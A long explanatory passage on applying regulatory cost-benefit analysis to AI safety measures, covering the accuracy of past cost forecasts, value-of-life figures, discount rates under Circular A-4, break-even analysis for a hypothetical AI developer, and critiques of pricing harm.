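The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later checked some of its own forecasts. *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations* (Kopits, McGartland and colleagues) describes four case studies covering five rules. The agency had little cost data and struggled to separate spending on pollution control from companies' other investments at the time. EPA (2014) called the evidence "insufficient to draw broad conclusions". AGC, whose members are building contractors, had read an interim version as showing overestimates, and objected in *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) that its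 members' experience was the exact opposite. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) added nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

### Simpson's objection

David Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argued in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) that such counts can't show that officials are biased, because most rules may turn out fairly cheap while a few turn out extremely expensive. Suppose officials forecast a cost of $10 million for each of ten rules, and nine cost $8 million while one costs $28 million. The forecast was too high for nine of the ten rules, but the total cost was $100 million, exactly as forecast.

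Costs are likely to be lopsided in this way because a total usually comes from multiplying one uncertain number by another, such as the cost per factory by the number of factories. In a simple case that Simpson worked out, about 60 per cent of the totals fall below the average, so the budget office's 16 overestimates against 12 underestimates are no sign of bias. Harrington and colleagues' 14 overestimates against three underestimates are harder to explain in this way, though a more lopsided set of costs could produce them.

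Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is misleading too. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 million or 150 million dollars, the right forecast is 100 million. That is twice the actual cost in one case and two-thirds of it in the other, so the average ratio is 1.33, which looks like an overestimate of a third.

Simpson then tested cost forecasts for 18 rules from four countries. If forecasts are right on average, a line fitted to the forecast and actual costs should have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.948, close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. But with so few rules, the true slope could plausibly lie between about 0.77 and 1.13, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. Eight of the rules were Dutch, and Dutch forecasts were unusually accurate, which other researchers have attributed to good national statistics.

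The errors on individual rules were much larger than any average bias. Forecasts ranged from a fifth to 11 times the actual cost. An analyst should therefore put a wide margin on both sides of an official figure rather than cut it by a standard percentage.

### Cost per company and total cost

A forecast of total cost can be too high even when officials underestimated what each company would pay:

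Total cost = cost per company × number of companies that change what they do

Suppose officials expect a law to make ten developers add a safety test that costs 3 million dollars and prevents 5 million dollars of harm at each developer:

| | Developers that add the test | Cost for each | Total cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10 | $3 million | $30 million | $50 million |
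| Someone invents a cheaper test | 10 | $2 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| The test costs more and half the developers ignore the law | 5 | $4 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| Half the developers already ran the test | 5 | $3 million | $15 million | $25 million |

Officials overestimated the total cost in all three outcomes, but the law is better value than they expected only if the test becomes cheaper. When half the developers ignore the law, the total cost falls by 10 million dollars, but the public loses half the benefit.

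This distinction changes the result for the 28 rules. Harrington and colleagues found that the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, overestimated unit costs, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, about as often as they underestimated them. The exception was rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Officials overestimated the unit cost of nearly all of these, perhaps because companies that can choose their own method look harder for a cheap one. Most overestimates of total cost occurred because officials expected a rule to achieve more than it did. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), an earlier version of the study by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, gives the example of OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, where companies spent far less than forecast, mainly because many did not fully comply.

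A law on the largest AI models would cover so few companies that officials could list them by name, but officials could still be wrong about which ones already run the required tests. If the law covers five similar developers, a mistake about one of them changes the estimated total cost by a fifth.

### Why forecasts miss

Officials usually estimate the cost of methods that already exist, but companies often find others. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that for nearly 70 per cent of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than the agency had expected. In 1986, when officials estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, nobody could yet produce the substitute HFC-134a commercially. Since 1991 most new American car air conditioners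 have used it. The extra computing needed for Anthropic's safeguards fell just as unexpectedly.

Such savings take time. The CFC rule took two years to prepare, and Harrington and colleagues suggest that when officials delay a rule, its cost may fall below a forecast that would have been about right if the rule had taken effect immediately. The savings are also not guaranteed. OSHA expected lead smelters to adopt cleaner processes, but the only American smelter using one went bankrupt in the mid-1980s.

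Officials also get much of their data from the companies they regulate, which benefit from a high estimate. Simpson cites a 1997 comparison of 12 industry forecasts, in which all were too high and 11 were more than double the actual cost. The comments that officials receive do little to correct this, because companies complain about low estimates but hardly anyone complains about high ones. This problem is probably worse in AI, where few outsiders know what it costs to test a leading model.

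A rule may also change after officials estimate its cost. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 rules, all of which became cheaper during drafting, and they suspect that final estimates often miss such changes. An estimate for California's SB 53 made before legislators removed the requirement for independent audits would likewise miss that change.

Omitted costs, by contrast, make estimates too low. The EPA's estimates for some hazardous waste rules left out waste such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, which the rules turned out to cover. The agency later exempted this waste, saving an estimated $200 million.

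Most comparisons of forecast and actual cost can't reveal a cost left out of both figures, because researchers match the same direct costs before and after. Harrington and colleagues list disrupted production and managers' diverted attention among the costs that agencies do not count. A forecast for Larkfield that left out a 30-day delay could match the company's later spending exactly and still omit most of the cost.

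### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart (2025) tried to check official cost estimates for AI rules without waiting for companies to comply. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with three rules.

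Two of the rules come from California's privacy law. One makes businesses assess the risks of processing personal data, and the other makes them tell people about automated decisions and let them opt out. The third is a proposed federal rule under which companies with very large AI models or computing clusters would report every quarter to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The estimates for the first year, in hours per company, were:

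| Rule | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", which suggested that officials systematically underestimate them. In the table, Claude's estimates are much higher than the official ones for all three rules, and Grok's are much higher for the two Californian rules. ChatGPT's range for automated decisions is mostly below the official range. On the federal rule, ChatGPT's figure is 16 per cent lower than the official figure and Grok's is 14 per cent higher. Both figures agree with the official one by the 25 per cent standard that researchers use for older rules.

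Rinehart's argument is stronger for costs after the first year. California's economists expected a business to spend 18 to 36 hours a year on risk assessments in that period, while ChatGPT's estimate was 40 to 150 hours and the other two models' was 150 to 240.

The official federal figure is uncertain. The Bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If the rule covered only five companies, 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 each, close to Claude's estimate. The Bureau's figure also applies to any year, whereas the models estimated the first year, when a company has to set up its procedures.

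A language model produces a likely answer from patterns in its training text, which may include other people's guesses about similar rules. No company had filed the federal report, so the three models had no real hours to learn from. Their answers would not be observations of cost even if all three had agreed, and models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. Rinehart took the idea from a project whose researchers interviewed 1,052 people, simulated them, and checked the simulated answers against the real ones. A similar test here would ask models about an older rule whose actual hours are known but were never published. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check, which is a reasonable use. An analyst could use them to find tasks that officials forgot.

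The article's dollar figures call for more caution. Rinehart uses the official numbers to put the ten-year cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. Those numbers are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, for a total of at most $765 million. The published total seems to be about ten times too high.

Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on their staff's judgement. California's economists asked people in industry about risk assessments, but relied on their own understanding of the rule for automated decisions.

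Companies' estimates have been little better. Three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, put the cost at 570,000 to 815,500 dollars a year for each company. For 333 hours of work, even the lower figure comes to more than 1,700 dollars an hour, so Wan must have assumed much more work. In the European Commission's survey on the AI Act's late technical standards, 40 per cent of companies could not say what the delay would cost them. All these figures are expectations, and most come from companies that would save money if the rules were weaker.

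### If AI does the compliance work

AI may make it cheaper to comply with AI rules. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that future systems will be able to test other models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write reports for regulators and train staff. If so, cost forecasts based on today's working hours would be too high. The two authors, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, both think this eases the trade-off between safety and innovation.

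They also list work that AI cannot make cheaper, such as guarding a data centre, tests that inherently need people, and any fixed waiting period. If AI did all the writing up for Larkfield's 3-million-dollar evaluation and half the work of building tests and judging results, the bill would fall by 950,000 dollars, to about 2 million. The 30-day delay, which cost society about 12 million dollars, would stay the same unless the tests also finished sooner.

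The paper proposes that some laws take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, a condition it calls an "automatability trigger". Its example is a law against exporting the weights of a model that would greatly help an untrained person make a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool existed to identify the models it covers. The tool would have to be wrong no more than 1 per cent of the time in either direction, cost no more than 10,000 dollars per model and be available to every company on fair terms.

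Such a trigger would spare legislators from having to predict when compliance will become cheap. It would also protect small companies, which a high fixed cost hurts most. But the authors acknowledge that the dangerous models may arrive before the tool, and the law would then start too late. They also expect that measuring how much an automated tool would save each company will be difficult.

The required accuracy may be impossible to prove. To be 95 per cent sure that a tool misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, officials would need to test it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, without a miss, and that many may never exist. The trigger is meant to encourage companies to build the tool, because every regulated firm would need one. However, the developers best able to build it might be the ones the law would restrict, and they would gain by waiting. Legislators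 could limit both problems by setting a date on which the law starts even without a tool.

### What to record now

Later checks usually fail because nobody kept the right data. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, a study of the EPA's rules on toxic air pollution, points to two obstacles that earlier researchers met, a lack of detailed data and the difficulty of constructing a believable baseline. Fraas and colleagues recommend deciding what to measure, and how, at the time a rule is adopted. For a law that requires safety evaluations, a developer like Larkfield would need to keep these records:

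| Record | When to make it | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on each existing test, and the approved budget for future tests | Before the law passes | Wrong baseline |
| Hours, computing and outside fees for each task | For each version of the model | Wrong cost per task |
| Whether each task serves the law, customers or both | When the work starts | Ordinary product work counted as compliance |
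| The method used, and the one officials priced | For each version | Cheaper or more expensive methods |
| Planned and actual launch dates, with the reason for each delay | For each version | Uncounted delay |
| General test scores before and after safety training | For each version | Uncounted loss of capability |
| Dangers found, and what the developer changed as a result | For each version | Overestimated benefits |

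Keeping the records would cost Larkfield about 21,000 dollars a year if it takes an employee four hours a week at 100 dollars an hour, compared with 8.4 million dollars for evaluating four versions of its model. Reviewers of the budget office's 2005 report suggested that major rules include a duty to collect such data. An AI law could include the same duty and require developers to give the records to an authority in confidence, since few would publish their costs voluntarily.

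Researchers would also need similar records from companies that the law does not cover, such as developers just below SB 53's revenue limit. If those developers' spending on tests rose as fast as that of companies just above the limit, the law probably caused little of the increase. The comparison would be rough because so few developers are near the limit, and some of those below it might start testing early, expecting to cross it.

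Recording the budget for future tests is most urgent, because Larkfield can't reliably reconstruct it later. Once the law is in force, a company has a reason to say it had never planned to run the tests if it wants the law repealed, or that it had planned them all along if it wants to look responsible.

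## Putting a value on harm avoided

To decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, an analyst has to estimate how much harm it prevents. Government agencies already express such estimates in money for rules on cars, pollution and household products, and much of the benefit of these rules often comes from fewer deaths.

### The value of a statistical life

Agencies multiply the number of deaths they expect a rule to prevent by the value of a statistical life. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission defines this value as a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death among them. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million as the value of a statistical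 life in analyses with a base year of 2025.

Economists estimate the value partly from wages. If a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,420 more than a similar job without that risk, workers are accepting the risk for $14.2 million per expected death. In other studies, researchers ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. DOT raises its figure, which was $9.1 million in 2012, as prices and real incomes grow.

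The value a regulator places on a life can decide whether a rule passes. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a value of $26 million for a child's life, twice the value for an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and now uses one value for all ages again. The main evidence for the higher value came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and the value of a life would have halved on a person's 18th birthday. The Commission also worried that it would appear to be inflating benefits to justify rules it wanted.

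Suppose Larkfield's model could help someone start an epidemic that kills 500 people. At DOT's value, the deaths come to $7.1 billion. If hospital care and lost output among the survivors add $2.9 billion, the total loss is $10 billion. The analyst should not add the wages the dead would have earned, because the amount people would pay to stay alive already includes that income. For a cyberattack, the main items would be repairs and interrupted services, since stolen money is largely a transfer.

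### Discounting and Circular A-4

A safety measure costs money now and may prevent harm years later, so the analyst has to discount the harm:

Present value = future value ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

American federal agencies take the discount rate from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing rules. The 2003 version sets a rate of 3 per cent, which reflects how people weigh spending now against spending later, and a rate of 7 per cent, which reflects the return on private investment that a rule might displace.

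The Biden administration replaced both earlier discount rates with a rate of 2 per cent in November 2023, up from 1.7 per cent in its draft, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The rate is lower for very distant effects, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell gives it as 1.1 per cent for the years 2164 to 2172.

The 2003 version applies in December 2026. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the old one. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* confirms that agencies must again use discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent in a cost-benefit analysis. The budget office also publishes a set of rates each year under a different circular, A-94, and the two sets are easy to confuse. OMB (2026)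 specifies that the A-94 rates are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, and do not apply to regulatory analysis.

The table shows what it is worth today to prevent a $10 billion loss in the future:

| When the loss would occur | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $8.2 billion | $7.4 billion | $5.1 billion |
| In 30 years | $5.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
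| In 100 years | $1.4 billion | $520 million | $12 million |

A high discount rate nearly always makes a rule look worse because, as OIRA notes, a rule's benefits never arrive well before its costs. The change has already reached agencies' everyday tools. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the EPA told its staff to change the rate they use.

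Economists disagree about which version of Circular A-4 was better. One of the experts who reviewed the 2023 draft writes in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most reviewers thought its changes to the discount rate were ill-advised. Another reviewer supported a revision, with caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026).

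The dispute over discount rates matters less for AI than for climate change if the harm from AI would come soon. Raising the rate from 3 to 7 per cent lowers the present value of a benefit ten years away by about a third, and that of a benefit a century away by 98 per cent. The 2003 circular also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on future generations.

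### What Larkfield's safety work has to achieve

The separate costs of making Larkfield's model safer can now be added up, counting one version of the model and one year of use:

| Item | Cost to society |
|---|---|
| Safety part of alignment fine-tuning | $6 million |
| Lost capability | $4 million |
| Computing for safeguards | $1 million |
| Safety evaluations | $3 million |
| 30-day delay, after subtracting rivals' extra profit | $10 million |
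| Total | $24 million |

The total would be $26 million with the fuller estimate of the delay's cost, which includes customers' losses. The total also leaves out the cost of harmless requests that the safeguards block.

If the only benefit is a lower chance of one particular harm, the measure is worth its cost when:

C < Δp × L

C is the cost, Δp is the fall in the probability of the harm, and L is the loss if the harm happens. An analyst who knows C and L but not Δp can turn the formula round and calculate how large Δp would have to be. This is a break-even analysis. For Larkfield's $24 million, the results are:

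| Loss if the harm happens | Fall in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 24 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 2.4 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 0.24 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.0024 percentage points, or about 1 in 42,000 |

At DOT's value, a trillion dollars corresponds to about 70,000 deaths. If the loss is ten years away, the analyst should discount it first. The figure of 0.24 percentage points for a $10 billion loss then rises to 0.32 at a discount rate of 3 per cent and to 0.47 at 7 per cent.

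A package of safety work can break even although part of it costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose all of Larkfield's safety work lowers the chance of the $10 billion epidemic by 0.36 percentage points, which is worth $36 million. Without the evaluations and the delay they cause, the reduction would be 0.30 points. Those two items prevent harm worth $6 million and cost $13 million. Larkfield should drop them, or find a way to test without delaying the launch, even though the whole package breaks even.

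### The missing probability

The answer depends on Δp, which safety evaluations rarely measure. A test can show that a model completes a hacking task or gives correct instructions for growing a virus. But the chance of an epidemic also depends on whether anyone tries to cause one, what else they would need, and whether they could do it without the model.

An analyst can at least split Δp into steps. With invented figures for the epidemic:

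| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's model has the dangerous ability | 10% |
| The tests detect it | 80% |
| Larkfield then makes the model safe or withholds it | 90% |
| Someone would otherwise have tried to use the model for an epidemic, and succeeded | 2% |
| That person could not have succeeded with another model | 50% |
| All five together | 0.072% |

Multiplying 0.072 per cent by $10 billion gives a benefit of $7.2 million, so the work is not worth $24 million. If the fourth figure were 10 per cent instead of 2, the benefit would be $36 million and the work would be worth doing. Larkfield could improve its estimate of the second figure by planting a dangerous ability in a test model and seeing whether its evaluators find it, but it cannot get the fourth figure from any test of the model.

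Even a good measurement of a safeguard can give a misleading idea of Δp, because an attacker can try more than once. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick its model from 86 to 4.4 per cent, a reduction of 95 per cent, but the risk may have fallen by less. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and the company might ban the attacker long before the fiftieth. The value of the safeguard therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how their chances of success are related, as well as on the success rate.

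Δp also depends on what Larkfield's rivals do. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model without safeguards, Larkfield's precautions may hardly change the chance of an epidemic. A law requiring the same precautions at both companies could reduce that chance much more.

Competition also helps explain why a company may ignore even an enormous loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing to build AI that can do all human intellectual work. The winner gains nearly everything, and a disaster would hurt both equally, whichever of them caused it. When a developer compares deploying now with letting its rival go first, the loss from a disaster is the same either way and cancels out. A larger disaster therefore does not slow the race. Each developer also counts only its own loss, so with two developers the loss to society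 is twice what either considers.

This result holds only if waiting offers no protection. If a developer that waits can use the time to make a disaster less likely, or can persuade its rival to wait too, the cost no longer cancels out. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the stage before a race begins. In that model, both sides can settle on restraint if the disaster would cost more than the winner would gain. But even where Tan's assumptions hold only roughly, an analyst can't infer L from what companies voluntarily spend on safety, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

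### Extreme losses

Almost any measure passes the break-even test if the possible loss is large enough. If a disaster killed all of the roughly 340 million Americans, the loss at DOT's value would be about $4,800 trillion, some 160 times what the country produces in a year. Larkfield's $24 million would break even if it lowered the chance of that disaster by 1 in 200 million. Nobody can distinguish a change that small from zero, or rule out that the measure raises the risk by as much, for example because the 30-day delay gives the lead to a more careless developer.

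The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009, in a paper on climate change, that the mathematics can break down completely. The result is known as the dismal theorem. It starts from the ordinary assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to someone who is poor. Suppose each halving of income makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. To find what a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is worth on average, an analyst multiplies its value at each level of income by the chance of that level, then adds up the results:

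| Future income, as a share of today's | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, if it falls slowly | Value × chance | Chance, if it falls quickly | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 1 in 200 | 0.08 | 1 in 800 | 0.02 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 1 in 400 | 0.16 | 1 in 6,400 | 0.01 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 1 in 800 | 0.32 | 1 in 51,200 | 0.005 |

If the chances fall quickly, the products shrink and their sum never exceeds 0.08, but if the chances fall slowly, each product is double the one before and the sum has no limit. Economists call the second kind of distribution fat-tailed. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when people have little experience of a danger, because their limited data cannot rule out very bad outcomes. Taken literally, his theorem means that society should give up almost any amount today for a slightly better guarantee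 against ruin.

Several economists replied that willingness to pay has a limit. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that the value is infinite only for the first small amount that society sets aside. Once people are certain to have something left, their income can no longer fall towards zero, so each further dollar set aside has a finite value. Robert Pindyck argued that the value of an extra dollar cannot rise without limit. Society also cannot pay more than it has. Weitzman accepted that the infinite result should not be taken literally. But the finite answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit, and there is little evidence for choosing one.

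The reply removes the infinite value from an analysis of AI risk, but the difficulty remains. Even if Americans could lose at most one year of national output, about $30 trillion, Larkfield's $24 million would break even with a reduction of less than 1 in a million in the probability of that loss.

#### How much a whole country should spend

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, and people cannot pay to remove large ones at the same rate. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from this point in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. If the danger is concentrated in the next 10 to 20 years and the spending removes it entirely, that is 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

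Real spending would remove only part of the risk. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend depends on the size of the risk, how much people value their lives compared with what they consume, and how much each extra dollar lowers the risk. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year can be justified, even without counting benefits to future generations. For the United States, 1 per cent is about $300 billion a year.

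One per cent of income is about $900 a year for each American, or $9,000 over ten years. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least about 0.09 percentage points. If the risk is 1 per cent, the spending has to remove about a tenth of it. If the risk is 0.05 per cent, even removing all of it would not be worth the money.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. The comparison makes the sums seem less strange, but it is a weak justification for them. The country may have given up too much or too little during the pandemic, and people knew far more about how Covid spread than anyone knows about how an AI catastrophe would happen.

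Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They consider a set of American programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost up to $400 billion and lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. They count only benefits to Americans alive today. If the catastrophe would kill the whole US population, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would prevent about 340,000 expected deaths at a cost of around $1.2 million each, less than a tenth of DOT's value.

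Shulman and Thornley aimed to show that the case for such spending does not depend on longtermism, the view that effects on people in the distant future matter most. Longtermism could justify extreme sacrifices today, which voters would reject. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports a large but limited programme.

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement that no experiment supports. At DOT's value, the programme would still break even if it lowered the risk by only about 1 in 12,000. Neither this paper nor Jones's shows that a particular safety measure is worth its price. Even if a country is right to spend $300 billion a year on AI safety, it could waste most of the money on tests that detect nothing.

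### Whether to state a number

Officials often know what a rule will cost but cannot put a value on its benefits. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defends break-even analysis for such cases in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). The 2003 circular also recommends it, calling it threshold analysis. Sunstein argues that it makes officials ask the right question, which is how large the benefits would have to be to justify the cost, without forcing them to invent a figure. Sometimes the answer is enough to decide. Few people would think Larkfield's safety work worthwhile if it had to lower the chance of an epidemic by 24 percentage points to break even, and few would object if the required reduction were only 1 in 10 million.

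Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, think agencies should have to do more than this. Their paper *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016) argues that agencies should state their best estimate of the benefits as a number, however rough. An official who approves Larkfield's package at a threshold of 0.24 percentage points must believe that the true figure is higher. If the official writes down an estimate of, say, 0.36, other people can challenge it, and the agency can correct it as evidence comes in. Nobody can check the official's reasoning if the record says only that the benefits "justify" the costs.

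Writing down the estimates also lets officials compare one rule with another. Suppose they think the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is 2 per cent, and they approve 20 safety rules because each could plausibly lower it by 0.24 percentage points. Together the rules would have to lower the chance by 4.8 percentage points, more than twice the whole risk. Each break-even analysis looks reasonable on its own, so the error appears only when someone adds up the estimates.

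Sunstein worries that a number based on almost no knowledge looks more reliable than it is. Agencies also avoid numbers because opponents can challenge the numbers in court. In 2023 a federal appeals court overturned a rule on window blinds partly because of arithmetic mistakes in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's analysis, and the Commission cited that case when it withdrew its higher value for children. Courts may be more lenient when an agency explains why it cannot quantify a benefit. Sunstein has speculated that a court would uphold a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis even if the agency put no figure on the benefits.

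For AI rules, Masur and Posner have the better argument, as long as the agency gives a range and shows the steps behind it. The five-step table gave 0.072 percentage points under one assumption about attackers and 0.36 under another. A single best guess would hide that gap, and the threshold of 0.24 alone would not show what the disagreement is about.

Officials can also apply break-even analysis to the step they know least about. With the other four figures unchanged, Larkfield's $24 million is worth spending if at least 1 in 15 releases of a dangerous model would lead someone to deliberately start an epidemic. Specialists in biology and terrorism can use past attempts to debate whether the rate is that high, but they could hardly do the same for a fall in probability of 0.24 percentage points.

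## Objections to cost-benefit analysis and other ways to decide

Some critics object to pricing harm at all, however carefully officials do it. *Pricing the Priceless* (Heinzerling and Ackerman, 2002), by a law professor and an economist, makes a well-known version of this case. It is about pollution rules, but most of its objections apply to any measure that saves lives, including Larkfield's tests.

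### The price of a life

Their central argument is that a risk of death can't be priced because a life has no price. Nobody can buy the right to kill someone for $6.3 million, the value of a statistical life they cite. A millionth of an infinite or immeasurable value is still infinite or immeasurable, they argue, so it makes no sense to value a one-in-a-million risk at $6.30.

The last step would rule out too much. If every small risk of death were an infinite loss, nobody could justify driving to the cinema and no government could justify building a road. People regularly accept small risks of death for small gains, which doesn't mean they would accept certain death for a price.

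Sunstein adds that officials can't avoid putting a value on preventing deaths by refusing to state a number. If a regulator rejects a test that costs $30 million and would prevent two deaths on average, it has acted as if preventing a death were worth less than $15 million. If it then requires a different test that costs $40 million per death prevented, nobody would notice without the figures that it could have saved more people for less money.

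But an implicit number doesn't explain a decision, because the regulator may have had reasons unrelated to the number of deaths. Heinzerling and Ackerman compare a day's skiing, a day's work on a building site, and drinking about 20 litres of water with arsenic at the old American legal limit. Each carries a risk of death just under one in a million. Most people think the government has a stronger duty to clean the water, because skiers choose their risk and people who drink tap water don't. Similarly, a company that buys Larkfield's model accepts some risk from its faults, but someone killed by an epidemic started with the model's help never agreed to that risk.

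This is a fair criticism of values taken from wages, which measure the risks workers accept for themselves rather than what voters want the government to guarantee to strangers. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed building a ski resort in a nearby wilderness, but would have skied there if someone had built it. An analyst can give extra weight to risks that people did not choose, but deciding how much is a moral judgement.

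Rights are even harder to price. Legislators can instead treat them as limits that no saving justifies crossing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It justifies the ban by the victims' dignity and privacy, without comparing costs and benefits in money. Cost still matters, because a developer whose system was not meant for such images has to take only "reasonable and adequate" precautions against them, and someone must decide when another filter would be unreasonably expensive.

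Even analysts who accept putting prices on harms often lack good prices. When the EPA studied arsenic in water, it had no estimate of what people would pay to avoid a non-fatal bladder cancer, so it used a figure for chronic bronchitis. An analyst would have even fewer estimates to borrow for an AI harm such as an unfairly refused loan. Break-even analysis avoids inventing a price, but officials still have to judge whether the benefit is large enough to justify the cost.

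### Deaths in the future

Heinzerling and Ackerman also object that discounting makes future deaths look trivial. At 7 per cent a year, 100 deaths 30 years from now count as much as 13 deaths today, although the people who die then will lose just as much.

The usual defence of discounting future lives is that money and lives need consistent treatment. Suppose $10 million spent on safety this year would prevent ten deaths. If the money were invested at 3 per cent instead, it would grow to $10.3 million and prevent 10.3 deaths next year. An analyst who counted deaths in every year equally would always recommend waiting another year, and the work would never start. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin pointed out this paradox in 1983.

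The paradox is a good reason to discount future deaths, but not at a rate of 7 per cent. People also pay more for safety as they get richer. If incomes and the value of a statistical life both grow by 2 per cent a year, 100 deaths in 30 years count as about 75 deaths today at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and as about 24 at 7 per cent. An analyst who leaves out this growth undervalues future deaths even by the standards of cost-benefit analysis.

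Critics also dispute how agencies discount the benefits of preventing slow diseases such as cancer. The White House budget office told agencies to count the benefit in the year the death would have occurred and discount it from then, even if a rule lowers the risk decades earlier. Heinzerling and Ackerman call this inconsistent because, if agencies are pricing risk, the benefit arrives when the risk falls. However, the price agencies use comes largely from risks of dying soon, such as accidents at work. People would probably pay less to avoid an equal risk of dying in 20 years, and discounting is a crude adjustment for that difference.

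### What analysts leave out

Critics also say that costs are easier to count than benefits. Larkfield can document the cost of its tests with invoices, but there is no such record for an epidemic that did not happen. If readers treat a missing benefit figure as zero, the totals are biased against regulation.

Cost-benefit analysis can be biased against regulation, but it can also be biased in favor of it. When the US budget office checked older rules, it found that agencies tend to overestimate benefits. Analysts also miss costs, such as the cost of delay, when they count only working hours and purchases.

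Some of the evidence that regulation is wasteful is also poor. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis often cite tables of the cost per year of life saved by different measures, which ranges from nothing to $99 billion. A study using such data concluded that the United States could save up to 60,000 more lives a year for the same money by choosing cheaper measures. Heinzerling and Ackerman reported that the government had never proposed any of the paper mill measures in one of these tables, including the one listed at $99 billion.

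In *What should OIRA do?*, Ackerman adds that American environmental laws have provided substantial protection without bankrupting any industry. This is good evidence that the laws were affordable, but a rule can be affordable and still achieve very little.

### Who pays and who is at risk

A measure can have a positive net benefit and still be unfair. Under the usual test, a measure passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Suppose that removing a safeguard saves ten million customers $2 each and causes one extra death on average. The customers gain $20 million and the death counts as $14.2 million, so the removal passes, although nobody compensates the person who dies.

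Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, argues that analysts should build fairness into the sum by giving more weight to people who are badly off. A simple version uses income:

Weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^ε

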